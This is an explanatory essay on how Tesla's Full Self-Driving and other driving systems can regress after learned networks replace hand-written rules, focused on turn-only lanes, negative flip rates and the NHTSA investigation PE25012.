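# Why a self-driving system can get worse at something after a learned model replaces hand-written rules

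## How driving software works with rules and with a learned model

Self-driving software reads a car's cameras and other sensors and sets the steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the decision-making part of that software by hand, largely as rules such as "in a turn-only lane, turn". This code grows as engineers add special cases, which are rules for one narrow situation, usually written after the system has failed in it. More recently, developers have replaced much of this code with neural networks that learn to drive from recordings. A car can then drive better on average but still fail in situations the old code handled, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane.

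*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the industry's shift to learned models to 2024 and 2025 and describes Tesla as one of the clearest examples. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) to owners as a driver-assistance system. The car steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, says 1.3 million vehicles have the software.

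### One junction, with modules and rules

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with traffic lights, and its route goes straight on. Fifty metres before the lights, the road divides into two lanes. The left lane has a left-turn arrow painted on it, and the right lane has an arrow pointing ahead. The car is in the left lane.

A modular system passes this scene through a chain of separate programs. Perception turns the camera images (and, in many cars, radar and laser measurements) into a list of things with positions and speeds. Here the list might include two lanes, an arrow for each, a green light and a van 30 metres ahead on the right. A localisation program places the car on a map, which may already record the arrows. Prediction forecasts where the van and other road users will be over the next several seconds. The planner combines all this with the route to choose the car's path and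 speed. Control turns that plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Hand-written rules can sit anywhere in this chain, but the ones that matter at the junction sit in the planner. They might amount to this (the wording is invented):

- If the lane allows only a left turn and the route goes straight on, look for a gap in the right-hand lane and move over.
- If no gap appears before the solid line begins, stay in the lane, turn left and ask the navigation for a new route.

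Suppose the paint at some junctions later wears away, and cars go straight on from the turning lane there. An engineer adds a third rule, which is to use the arrow stored in the map where the painted one is unreadable. Rules can also take the form of penalties. Many planners generate a number of candidate paths, add up the penalties for each and choose the path with the lowest total. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road, where someone has to set the penalties in advance for driving through the water and for swinging into the oncoming lane.

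A hand-written rule gives the engineers a condition they can read and test. If perception detects the arrow, the rule fires every time. If the car still goes straight, they can check the log to see whether perception missed the arrow or the planner mishandled it.

The system is weakest where one module passes information to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a planner may work from delayed or simplified summaries that discard information from the original sensor stream. If snow half covers an arrow, the planner may receive it as an arrow or not at all. The list of rules is also never complete. Nebot and Berrio Perez regard the range of driving situations as effectively unlimited, and describe engineers spending years on rare ones that human drivers handle by intuition.

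Modular systems already use a good deal of machine learning, mostly in perception. FSD before version 12 was one such hybrid. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD v12 releases to employees, could be included in Holiday Update*, neural networks interpreted the car's surroundings and hand-written code handled the steps after that. So when people say Tesla replaced rules with a network, they mainly mean it replaced those later steps.

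### The same junction, with a learned policy

An end-to-end model handles the approach with a single learned system, which developers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving plan or controls. According to Elluswamy's 2026 account, Tesla's network takes in camera video, sound, map and navigation data, and the car's own motion, and it outputs the next steering and acceleration. As a rough illustration, he said that thirty seconds of video from seven cameras, with the other inputs, makes about two billion tokens (the small pieces into which a network divides its input), which the network must reduce to two tokens.

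What happens in between depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. No programmer sets them one by one. In imitation learning, the basic method, a training program sets them by making the network reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. One training clip might show a person's approach to the junction: the video, the speed, the route, and what the driver then did with the wheel and pedals. The network receives everything except the driver's action and computes an action of its own. A formula called the loss measures how far apart the two are. In its simplest form, for N clips, it is

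L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ‖π_w(o_i, r_i) − a_i‖²

Here o_i stands for what the sensors recorded in clip i, r_i for the route and a_i for the driver's action. The learned policy π_w is a network with weights w that outputs a driving action for any input. If the driver turned the wheel 20 degrees left and the network outputs 5 degrees left, the steering error adds 15², or 225, to the sum. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes those changes, then repeats the process with the next batch of clips.

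If many clips show drivers turning left from lanes with left arrows, weights that produce a left turn there have a lower loss, so training moves towards them even though the procedure includes no rule about lanes or arrows. The finished policy may behave exactly as if it contained such a rule. But no line of code enforces the behaviour, so it is only as dependable as the clips and the training have made it.

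The route has to be among the inputs because, as Guan and colleagues explain, the same view of the road can call for different actions depending on where the car is going. If r is left out of the formula, and half the drivers at a junction steer 20 degrees left while the other half go straight on, the squared loss is smallest at 10 degrees, which no driver chose. Conditional imitation learning addresses this by giving the policy a command such as "turn left" along with the images. In the turn-only lane, though, the command and the arrow disagree. The hand-written rule resolves that conflict explicitly, whereas the response of a policy trained by imitation depends on its learned weights, and the clips offer little guidance if few drivers in them faced the same conflict.

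In 2025, Elluswamy listed the route among the network's inputs. In its notes for FSD 14.2.2.5, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), Tesla says it put "navigation and routing into the vision-based neural network" to handle blocked roads and detours. This suggests that a separate program had previously worked out the route and passed it to the network, though Tesla doesn't say so.

Tesla selects which examples of drivers' behavior the network copies. Elluswamy spoke in 2025 of 500 years' worth of driving, more than the company could ever store, from which it extracts a small, varied part. Tesla uses triggers to catch particular events and small networks to find particular scenarios. It also compares what the model predicted with what happened.

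Nebot and Berrio Perez describe reinforcement learning as a second training stage after imitation. It adjusts the policy to earn a higher numerical reward for things like wider safety margins, smoother driving and obeying the law, often in simulations of rare situations. Tesla also has this stage, and its notes for FSD 14.3.8, in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), list an upgrade to it. People design the reward, so they can reintroduce a traffic rule as a penalty during training, whereas the hand-written rule was a command that the software followed while driving.

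Engineers can also have the network produce extra outputs, such as the positions of objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, or an explanation in ordinary language. Elluswamy describes these as debugging aids, and said in 2025 that only the control actions matter in the car in the end. If the car goes straight from the turning lane, such outputs may show whether the network detected the arrow, but they can't guarantee that the network will use the arrow when it steers.

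### Tesla's switch from version 11 to version 12

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, live-streamed a drive through Palo Alto with Elluswamy in a Model S running an unreleased version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's statement that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". Musk said the old control code handled roundabouts explicitly, while the new version had no lines of code for roundabouts, speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists. During the drive, the car gave way properly at a roundabout, did not fully stop at a stop sign, and nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened.

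Customers began to receive version 12 in early 2024. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) quoted the release note, in which Tesla said it had replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, had heard from the internal test fleet that the new version was smoother and more natural in some cases and "getting dumber in other cases". This is hearsay, and he named no cases, but it is an early report of a system getting worse at some things after a learned model replaced hand-written rules.

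The release note covered only city streets. On highways, FSD kept using its older driving stack (the full set of driving programs) for most of 2024, although Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 replaced the entire stack.

Tesla had come to think that human preferences were too hard to write down as code, and it then replaced the highway stack in stages. Its pickup, the Cybertruck, got the change first, in version 12.5.5 (Tesla Oracle, *Tesla rolls out Cybertruck FSD v12.5.5 (2024.32.20) with End-to-End on Highway*). Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, dates the highway change to the end of September 2024. A wide release to cars with Tesla's newer computer, HW4, followed in November with version 12.5.6.3. Elluswamy promised highway driving "even safer than the previous explicit control stack" in an announcement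 quoted in Electrek's *Tesla pushes end-to-end neural networks for highway driving*. Owners of cars with the older HW3 computer waited for version 12.6, which Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)* (2024) dates to 30 December.

These dates determine which before-and-after comparisons involve replaced rules. An update can also make driving worse without replacing rules with a network. In the same November article, Lambert complained that version 12.5.4.2 had made his HW3 car worse. At a highway exit it had taken hundreds of times, the car swung so far that it was on the shoulder by the time he took control. His car did not yet have the end-to-end highway network, so the fault probably arose in the old stack.

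The current version is FSD V15. Tesla began sending it to a first wave of customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release for December (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*). The first build, 15.0.1, went only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*). By 3 December, Tesla was sending 15.0.2 to cars outside China, according to a short post on the Chinese portal Sina (电动知士, 2026, *特斯拉FSD V15.0.2海外推送*). Most cars probably still run a release of version 14. Tesla says that V15 upgrades every part of the end-to-end network and improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) notes that the company gives no starting figure.

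### What "end-to-end" leaves open

People use "end-to-end" for quite different designs, so you can't tell from the term how much hand-written code a car still contains. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that goes directly from camera images to steering. They use it for any system whose developers optimise it as a whole for the final driving plan. That includes research models like UniAD, which has recognisable parts for detecting objects, mapping, prediction and planning, all trained to serve the plan.

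Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also fits the wider sense of "end-to-end". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes three learned modules in Waymo's cars. One locates individual objects quickly and precisely. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets the scene as a whole. The third uses both outputs to determine what the car should do, and training uses its errors to adjust the other two. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which is compatible with having modules. Waymo keeps the modules partly so that its engineers can test each one separately.

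Any of these kinds of system can also include a rule check, which is hand-written code that inspects a learned policy's plan and can veto or alter it. Guan and colleagues list safety filters among the components that modern end-to-end systems often retain. The start-up Wayve advertises a single driving model, but its own diagram shows a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. The article also raises the possibility that Wayve and Tesla play down the modularity of their systems for the benefit of investors, a suspicion with more evidence behind it for Wayve than for Tesla.

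Nobody outside Tesla knows how much code the company kept. Musk's remark and the release note cover only what it removed. In *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, Tesla says a neural network is "at the core" of FSD and argues that its way of choosing a trajectory does not fit deterministic, rule-based regulation. Tesla also lists driver monitoring, "context-aware system limits" and safety features such as automatic emergency braking, but does not say what code remains around the network or when that code can overrule the network's steering.

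A few details hint that the software still has hand-written parts. The notes for version 12.6 mention a "redesigned controller for smoother, more accurate tracking", which sounds like a separate part that makes the car follow a path. That doesn't quite fit Elluswamy's description of a network that outputs steering and acceleration directly, though the controller could itself be learned. Nedelea reports that in V15, a mode for bicycle racks switches off automatic parking, and that if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for the same speed camera, the software stores that preference. Counting overrides and storing a preference for one camera looks like something a programmer wrote.

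The hints don't show whether any rule about turn-only lanes survived, as a rule check or in some other form. Tesla has not published a list of the rules it deleted, so an outsider who sees a new version fail cannot trace the failure to a particular line of code that used to prevent it. They have to compare how the cars behave in different versions instead.

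## What counts as a regression

A regression is a situation that the old version of a system handled and the new version, under the same conditions, handles less reliably or not at all. The term comes from the software industry. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains that it means a deterioration after an update, and that an update can cause one even if it improves average performance. If a car goes straight on from a turn-only lane, that is a fault, but it is a regression only if the previous version would have handled the same situation more reliably.

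The conditions have to match too, including the junction, route, traffic and weather, as well as the car's cameras and computer. Engineers can repeat all of these in a simulator, which is never possible on a public road. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that takes one failure of a driving program and generates variations of the scene that preserve its cause. After an update, engineers can rerun all the variations to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. To look for regressions, they would do the same with scenes that the old version passed.

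The definition includes the words "less reliably" because the same version can act differently on different visits to the same place. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera interviewed 17 FSD users for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One had driven through some junctions "a hundred times" and said the car did the same thing 98 times and then something else "out of the blue". A driver who first sees such a lapse the day after an update might blame the update, but the old version may have lapsed just as often.

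### Changes that are easy to mistake for regressions

The old code may have failed at that junction too, without anyone filming it. This is possible even if the old code had a special case, because the perception system may not have detected the arrow that should have triggered the rule.

The road or the map may also have changed. Suppose a city repaints a through lane as a turning lane, and the car's map still shows the old arrow. A driver who remembers the car managing this junction last month is comparing its performance under different lane markings. A fair test would run the old version with the new markings, and usually only the developer can do that.

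Complaints can increase just because more cars use the system. If 100,000 cars have the software and one in 1,000 produces a complaint about lane choice each month, there will be 100 complaints a month. If the fleet then grows to 400,000 cars and the complaint rate halves, there will be 200. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of cars or miles driven corrects for this, provided the new owners drive on similar roads and are about as likely to complain.

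Deliberate trade-offs are harder to classify. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes a driver whose car often ended up in the wrong lane. After an update made the car ask for confirmation before changing lanes, the driver began to trust it more. The new version completes fewer lane changes without help, but the developer has changed what the car is meant to do. It seems reasonable to call a change a regression only where the new version fails by a standard that the developer still holds. A developer may knowingly accept a few new failures by that standard in exchange for removing many others, but the new failures are still regressions.

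### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is one test case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues measure regression by the negative flip rate (NFR), which is the number of these cases divided by the number of all test cases, N:

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[old version right on case i and new version wrong on case i]

Each term in the sum is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with 1,000,000 lane choices, the old code fails 1,000 and the new model fails 400. The old code got 300 of those 400 right.

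| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code right | 998,700 | 300 | 999,000 |
| Old code wrong | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 999,600 | 400 | 1,000,000 |

The new model fixes 900 old failures and adds 300 new ones, so the system has 600 fewer failures overall but 300 regressions. The negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the old system handled correctly and the new one fails, is only 0.03%, but three quarters of the remaining failures are new.

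The two totals don't show how many of the failures are new. If failures fall from 1,000 to 400, anywhere from none to all of the remaining 400 could be new. We also can't tell from Tesla's 25-fold figure for V15 how many of the remaining critical interventions happen where the previous version needed none. Negative flips can't outnumber the new version's failures, so a low total does at least limit them.

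Yan and colleagues also divide the number of flips by the number expected if the two versions failed independently. In the example, the old code gets 99.9% of all choices right, so under independence it would get right about 399.6 of the 400 choices the new model gets wrong. The actual number is 300, so the relative negative flip rate is 75%.

Where the new failures occur also matters. Suppose 2,000 of the million choices involve a turn-only lane and a route that goes straight, and the old code handled all of them correctly. If all 300 new failures are among those 2,000, the failure rate in that situation has risen from zero to 15%, even though the overall rate has more than halved.

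### Negative flips when one network replaces another

Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers, which are networks that assign each photograph to a category. The two had the same design (ResNet-152) and the same training images, and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one network with the other causes new errors on about 5.2% of the images. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 reduced the error rate considerably but still caused new errors on 3% of the images.

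This happens because training minimises an average. Many different settings of the weights reach about the same average error but make their errors on different images, and the ordinary loss doesn't take into account which images the previous model got right. The researchers therefore added a term, "focal distillation", that penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with six times the weight on images that the old one classified correctly. For a smaller network, ResNet-18, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Just giving those images extra weight in the ordinary loss only cut the negative flip rate to 5.72%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and the new model lowered it to 1.70%, but the researchers consider the computation this requires impractical at scale.

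The old and new networks in these experiments had learned from the same images, so their failures partly overlapped. A network has less in common with hand-written code than with another network, so I expect their failures to overlap less, but the experiments don't test this.

More recent work finds the same pattern in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the update, and the new versions failed between 10 and 17 of those. (Sheng and Lu divide by the cases that the old version got right, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of Yan and colleagues.)

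A new version can fail on cases that the old version handled correctly and with confidence, so a developer who retests only the old version's near-failures will miss some regressions. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's confidence in its answers predicted negative flips. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated where confidence had been low. On the programming problems, low confidence predicted flips poorly, and for some updates it did worse than chance. No other signal they tried worked across all tasks and updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also notes that a slight shift in a model's decision boundaries can make a confident, correct prediction wrong.

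Two experiments from 2026 give counts for driving.

| Change to the driving policy | Scenes | Repaired | New failures | Failed by both | Change in total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training method (Zhang and colleagues) | 658 | 93 | 20 | 198 | 73 fewer |
| Retraining of the whole network (Guan and Li) | 1,708 | 111 | 593 | 133 | 482 more |
| Correction in selected states only (Guan and Li) | 1,708 | 117 | 13 | 127 | 104 fewer |

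*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned policies on the same recorded scenes. The new policy failed 20 scenes that the old one had passed, and these are regressions. In one of them, the old policy had a perfect score and the new one planned a path off the drivable area. Both policies failed another 198 scenes. These are shared faults, which can't be told apart from the regressions by looking only at the new policy. The test set consisted of scenes that had initially ended in failure, so the proportions don't carry over to ordinary driving.

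In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) used a closed-loop test, in which the system's own actions determine what it meets next. Their original policy, a neural network, collided or left the drivable area in 244 of the 1,708 scenes. They first retrained the whole network on scenes where it had driven unsafely, which repaired 111 of the 244 but made 593 safe scenes unsafe, so this policy was also much worse overall. It scored better on efficiency and worse on risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Their own method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a correction only when the software estimates that the car is heading for trouble and can still recover. This method repaired slightly more scenes than retraining did and made only 13 safe scenes unsafe. Regressions are evidently common when developers change a driving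 network, but their number depends heavily on how the developers change it. Neither experiment involved replacing hand-written rules with a network.

### Why new faults are hard on a supervising driver

FSD relies on the driver to step in when the software fails, and drivers learn where it is likely to fail. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) describes how drivers build a mental model of the system through repeated use. It defines over-trust as trusting the system with a task it cannot handle. By that definition, a regression can suddenly turn justified trust into over-trust, even though the driver has done nothing different.

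Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect of updates with an online game. Paid players had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Players who always accepted the advice would average zero, so the only way to make money was to learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

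Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and their scores improved. For others, it introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. Those players did worse than players who had no update, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

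Bansal and colleagues mention that similar problems arise with Tesla's over-the-air updates, but a driver gets less feedback than the players did. The players saw the result of every decision, and Marvin was wrong often enough for them to relearn quickly. In the lane-choice example, a driver whose car makes 50 lane choices a day would encounter a failure about every 20 days with the old code and every 50 days with the new model. The driver has good reason to relax and little chance to discover that most of the remaining failures are in new places.

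This can cancel the improvement. Suppose drivers miss 1% of the failures they have learned to expect and 5% of the unfamiliar ones (both rates are invented). With the old code, they miss 10 of the 1,000 failures. With the new model, they miss 16, made up of 1 of the 100 familiar failures and 15 of the 300 new ones. At these failure counts, the new model is worse whenever drivers are more than three times as likely to miss an unfamiliar failure as a familiar one. Below that ratio, drivers miss fewer failures with the new model than with the old code, so a regression doesn't automatically make a supervised car more dangerous.

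Some evidence suggests that FSD users have to relearn the system after an update. One person Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed said that after a software update "you had to restart each trust again", by watching what the car could and couldn't now do. The interviews took place between March and July 2024, when version 12 was reaching customers. But the sample is small, and most of the participants used FSD for nearly all their driving, so they may be more alert to changes than a typical owner. A driver who takes this much care after every update is also partly protected against regressions, and is in less danger than one who reads that the new version is better and supervises it less.

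### The argument for unnoticed regressions

The reason to expect regressions after a developer deletes hand-written rules can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. **The old code handled the case.** A rule in the code is not enough for this, since the old version may have failed there anyway.
2. **After the deletion, only training can supply the behaviour.** This is false if the developer kept a rule check that covers the case, or if a separate navigation program keeps the car out of the lane in the first place.
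3. **Training covers the case thinly or teaches something else.** For a common situation this may well be false, since millions of clips can show drivers doing the right thing. It is more plausible for the rare situations that special cases used to cover.
4. **Release tests miss the failure.** Here the developer has the most control. Every deleted special case describes a situation that once caused trouble, so the old code could serve as a list of tests for the new model.

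If all four conditions are true of the same case, the behaviour can degrade without the developer noticing before release. How often this happens has to be measured. Needing all four conditions does not necessarily make it rare, because they are not independent. A situation that seldom occurs on the road will be scarce in the training clips, and also in the tests if the developer draws those from the same recordings.

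To show a regression, outsiders who film FSD failing after an update also need evidence that the old version handled the same place under similar conditions, because Tesla has not published the deleted rules.

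## Turn-only lanes and what the public record shows

Turn-only lanes are a good place to look for such evidence because the error is easy to recognise, drivers complain about it, and the US road-safety regulator has been investigating it since October 2025.

### What the car has to do

In the United States, a turn-only lane usually has an arrow and the word ONLY painted on it, often with a sign beside or above the road. Tyres wear the paint away, and queued cars hide it when the junction is busiest. A sign above the road stays visible, but the software has to match each arrow on the sign to a lane.

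A map can supply the same information in advance, provided the car knows which lane it is in. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by more than the width of a lane, roughly 3.5 metres, so the software has to use the cameras as well. If it is wrong by one lane, it can mistake a left-only lane for one that goes straight on. The map and the paint may also disagree, and always trusting one of them isn't safe, because the city may have repainted the road since it was mapped or the arrow may be too worn for the camera to read correctly.

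The car also has to act early enough. At the junction described earlier, the road divides 50 metres before the lights, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in under four seconds. On a wider road, the lanes may separate much farther from the lights, and the car may have to cross two of them in traffic.

A planner with hand-written rules can handle this with a lane graph. The graph stores each stretch of lane as a point and links one stretch to another wherever a car may legally go. A left-turn lane has a link only to the road on the left. If the route goes straight on, the software searches backwards from the far side of the junction and finds no permitted path through that lane. It then counts the lane changes the car needs to reach a lane that does have such a path, and starts moving over when

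d ≤ k · v · T

Here d is the distance left before the solid line, k the number of lane changes, v the speed and T the time to allow for each change, including the wait for a gap. Take a speed of 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and 15 seconds per change. A car one lane away has to start 210 metres out, and a car two lanes away 420 metres. If the camera can first read the arrow from 60 metres, the car has about four seconds left, so on a busy road the software needs the map or an early sign. (The 15 seconds and the 60 metres are only illustrations.)

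Engineers can test this calculation without a car by giving it a graph and a route and checking the answer. But if the graph wrongly includes a straight-on link from a left-turn-only lane, the rule will send the car straight on every time.

An end-to-end model has to learn from its training clips to respond to a mismatch between its lane and its route several hundred metres ahead. Drivers in the clips often move over before any arrow is in view because they know the road, so the video may not contain the reason for what they did. However, a learned policy can use clues that few engineers would write rules for. For example, if every car in the left lane is indicating left, that lane is probably for turning.

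### Four different errors

A car that goes straight from a turn-only lane is where other drivers don't expect it. There may be no lane for it on the far side, because the space opposite a left-turn lane is often the left-turn lane for oncoming traffic. A car that turns from a through lane cuts across the path of anyone in the turn lane beside it.

A car that chooses its lane too late doesn't necessarily break the law. It can miss its turn and take another route, which adds a few minutes to the trip. Choosing late becomes dangerous if the car cuts across other lanes at the last moment or makes the turn from the wrong lane.

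A wrong map can cause any of these errors even when the rest of the system works properly. One owner of a car with version 10.69.25, which came before the switch to a learned planner, watched a new navigation display of the lanes at the next junction. At one junction it showed three straight-on lanes as right-turn lanes, and the car tried to leave the left lane unnecessarily. The owner guessed that the mapmaker had mistaken a short median for a divider between two one-way roads. At another, it showed six straight-on lanes and one right-turn lane, although the three on the left should have been left-turn lanes. The owner was turning right, so nothing went wrong, but a car going straight on with that map could have done so from a left-turn lane, even if its rule was flawless.

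A bystander cannot tell whether a car followed an incorrect map or failed to follow a correct one. To find out, an investigator needs to know what the cameras detected, what the map contained and when the software chose its lane.

### Investigation PE25012

On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation, which is the first stage of its procedure for safety defects. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), puts the number of cars at 2,882,566 and includes all those equipped with "FSD (Supervised)" or "FSD (Beta)". The investigation therefore covers software from before and after version 12.

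NHTSA had 58 reports at that point. Of these, 44 were complaints from owners and drivers, 3 came from the media, and 11 were crash reports under the agency's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The agency sorted most of the 58 reports into three groups.

| Alleged behaviour with FSD engaged | Crash-order reports | Complaints | Media reports |
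|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on red, not stopping fully, or misreading the signal | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| All reports in the case | 11 | 44 | 3 |

The columns don't add up to the totals because some complaints alleged more than one failure, and at least two of the 44 seem to fit none of the groups.

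Eleven reports about lane use is a small number for nearly 2.9 million cars, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a failure rate from them. A driver who takes over in time has little reason to write to a federal agency, and the Standing General Order only covers crashes. One crash can also produce both a manufacturer's report and a complaint, so the eleven reports may describe fewer than eleven events. NHTSA gives one figure for both lane-use errors, so we don't know how many of the cars went straight from a turn-only lane.

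The four crash reports are probably the strongest evidence in the group, because the manufacturer was legally required to submit them. NHTSA still uses the word "alleging" for all eleven. It is firmer about the case as a whole, writing that it has identified incidents in which FSD's commands made cars break traffic laws.

The agency's main concern is whether a driver can stop such an error in time. Some complainants said FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. The lack of warning matters in a turn-only lane because a car about to go straight looks just like one about to turn until it enters the intersection.

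Some of the red-light crashes apparently happened after the car had come to a complete stop. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview of the Tesla investigations, says the investigators concluded from this that the fault might lie in the software's decisions rather than its detection of the light. NHTSA's opening document describes the stops but doesn't draw that conclusion, and it also mentions complaints that the car detected or displayed the wrong signal. It gives no comparable detail about the lane errors, so we can't tell from it whether the cars missed the arrows or detected them and went straight anyway.

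### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports. It again listed both lane-use errors but gave no separate count for them, so the October figures remain the latest for turn-only lanes. EVMagz noted that NHTSA had not disclosed where the newly reported incidents took place. The locations matter because several of the October incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had since taken action.

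The letter defines the system under investigation as "all versions" of FSD. It also widens the lane-use category to include improper lane use away from junctions. For every incident Tesla knows of, the agency asks for the FSD version, the coordinates, the map version there, the type of violation, and the available logs and video.

For incidents with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the software classified the lane-use signs and lane arrows, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and which lane the software planned to use. With those answers, an engineer could usually tell whether the software missed an arrow, had a wrong map, or chose a lane too late. But most lane errors probably end with the driver taking over and avoiding a crash, and NHTSA gets no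 such timeline for those. The only record is whatever logs and video Tesla kept.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. On 15 January, NHTSA extended most of the deadlines to 23 February in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla had explained that a keyword search returned many irrelevant items and that it still had to review 8,313 records manually, at about 300 a day. These records were search results, not known violations. In further memos, NHTSA set a 9 March deadline for the logs and video on 20 February, and on 20 March it let Tesla deliver the crash information in stages up to 17 April.

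All those dates have passed, and Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. On 2 September 2026, Sina still described PE25012 as a preliminary evaluation, with no recall ordered, and later news reports mention no change. NHTSA can close the case, upgrade it to an engineering analysis or seek a recall. The figures in the December letter already add up to 80 reports, so Sina's statement that the number had grown to about 80 by mid-2026 is not evidence of growth since December.

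PE25012 is easily confused with EA26002, a separate FSD investigation that NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026. EA26002 concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the 24-part demand for information that the agency sent in that case on 2 July. Neither the upgrade nor the demand is evidence about turn-only lanes.

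### Lane errors before and after version 12

Quite a few reports of these errors date from the years of hand-written planning, so the learned planner probably did not introduce them.

In September 2022, CleanTechnica published *Can Someone Explain To Me Why Tesla FSD Can’t Choose The Correct Lane?*, a review of Tesla FSD version 10.69.2 by the editor of an electric-car website who owned Tesla shares. His car repeatedly failed to move into the lane it needed for its next turn. This happened for left and right turns, on slow and fast streets, and even with a mile of empty road in which to change lanes. He had noticed the problem when he first got the software almost a year earlier, and had since learned that other owners had it too.

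In an even earlier case, the driver of a Model Y reported that the car went into the wrong lane during a left turn and that another vehicle then hit it, according to Teslarati's *NHTSA clarifies Tesla probe on FSD Beta accident*. That error is different from going straight on, but it also predates version 12.

The most direct evidence from that period is a recall. In February 2023, a year before customers began to receive version 12, Tesla recalled cars with FSD Beta (recall 23V-085). One of the listed faults was driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. The older software therefore made this error often enough for Tesla to recall cars over it.

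The recall doesn't rule out a regression, though. If Tesla's remedy, a software update, added special cases for turn-only lanes, version 12 may have removed them a year later. A fair comparison would then be between version 12 and the repaired version 11, because version 10 still had the fault.

Reports from version 12 onwards describe similar trouble. One owner wrote about a junction where the road splits into three branches. The route took the middle branch, which the navigation treats as straight on, but version 12 put on the left indicator every time. When the light turned green, the car behaved inconsistently and never well. The owner could not remember the car handling this junction correctly since "V11 maybe".

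This account comes closer than the others to showing a regression, because it describes the same junction before and after the switch, but it is still weak evidence. The owner was unsure which version had last handled the junction correctly, and was using what he called a loose definition of "correctly". He doesn't mention any recordings or say how often the old version succeeded. The fault also involves choosing between three branches, which is related to the turn-only problem but isn't the same.

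Another owner compared two versions released after the switch. Version 12.3 tended to hesitate after starting a lane change. Version 12.4 hesitated less, but it made six lane changes on one stretch of road, most of them unnecessary. The last was necessary to get out of a right-turn-only lane. The owner suspected that the problem came from conflicting map data and several turning lanes close together. If version 12.4 was worse at choosing lanes, deleting the city-street code can't have been the cause, because that code was already gone in version 12.3.

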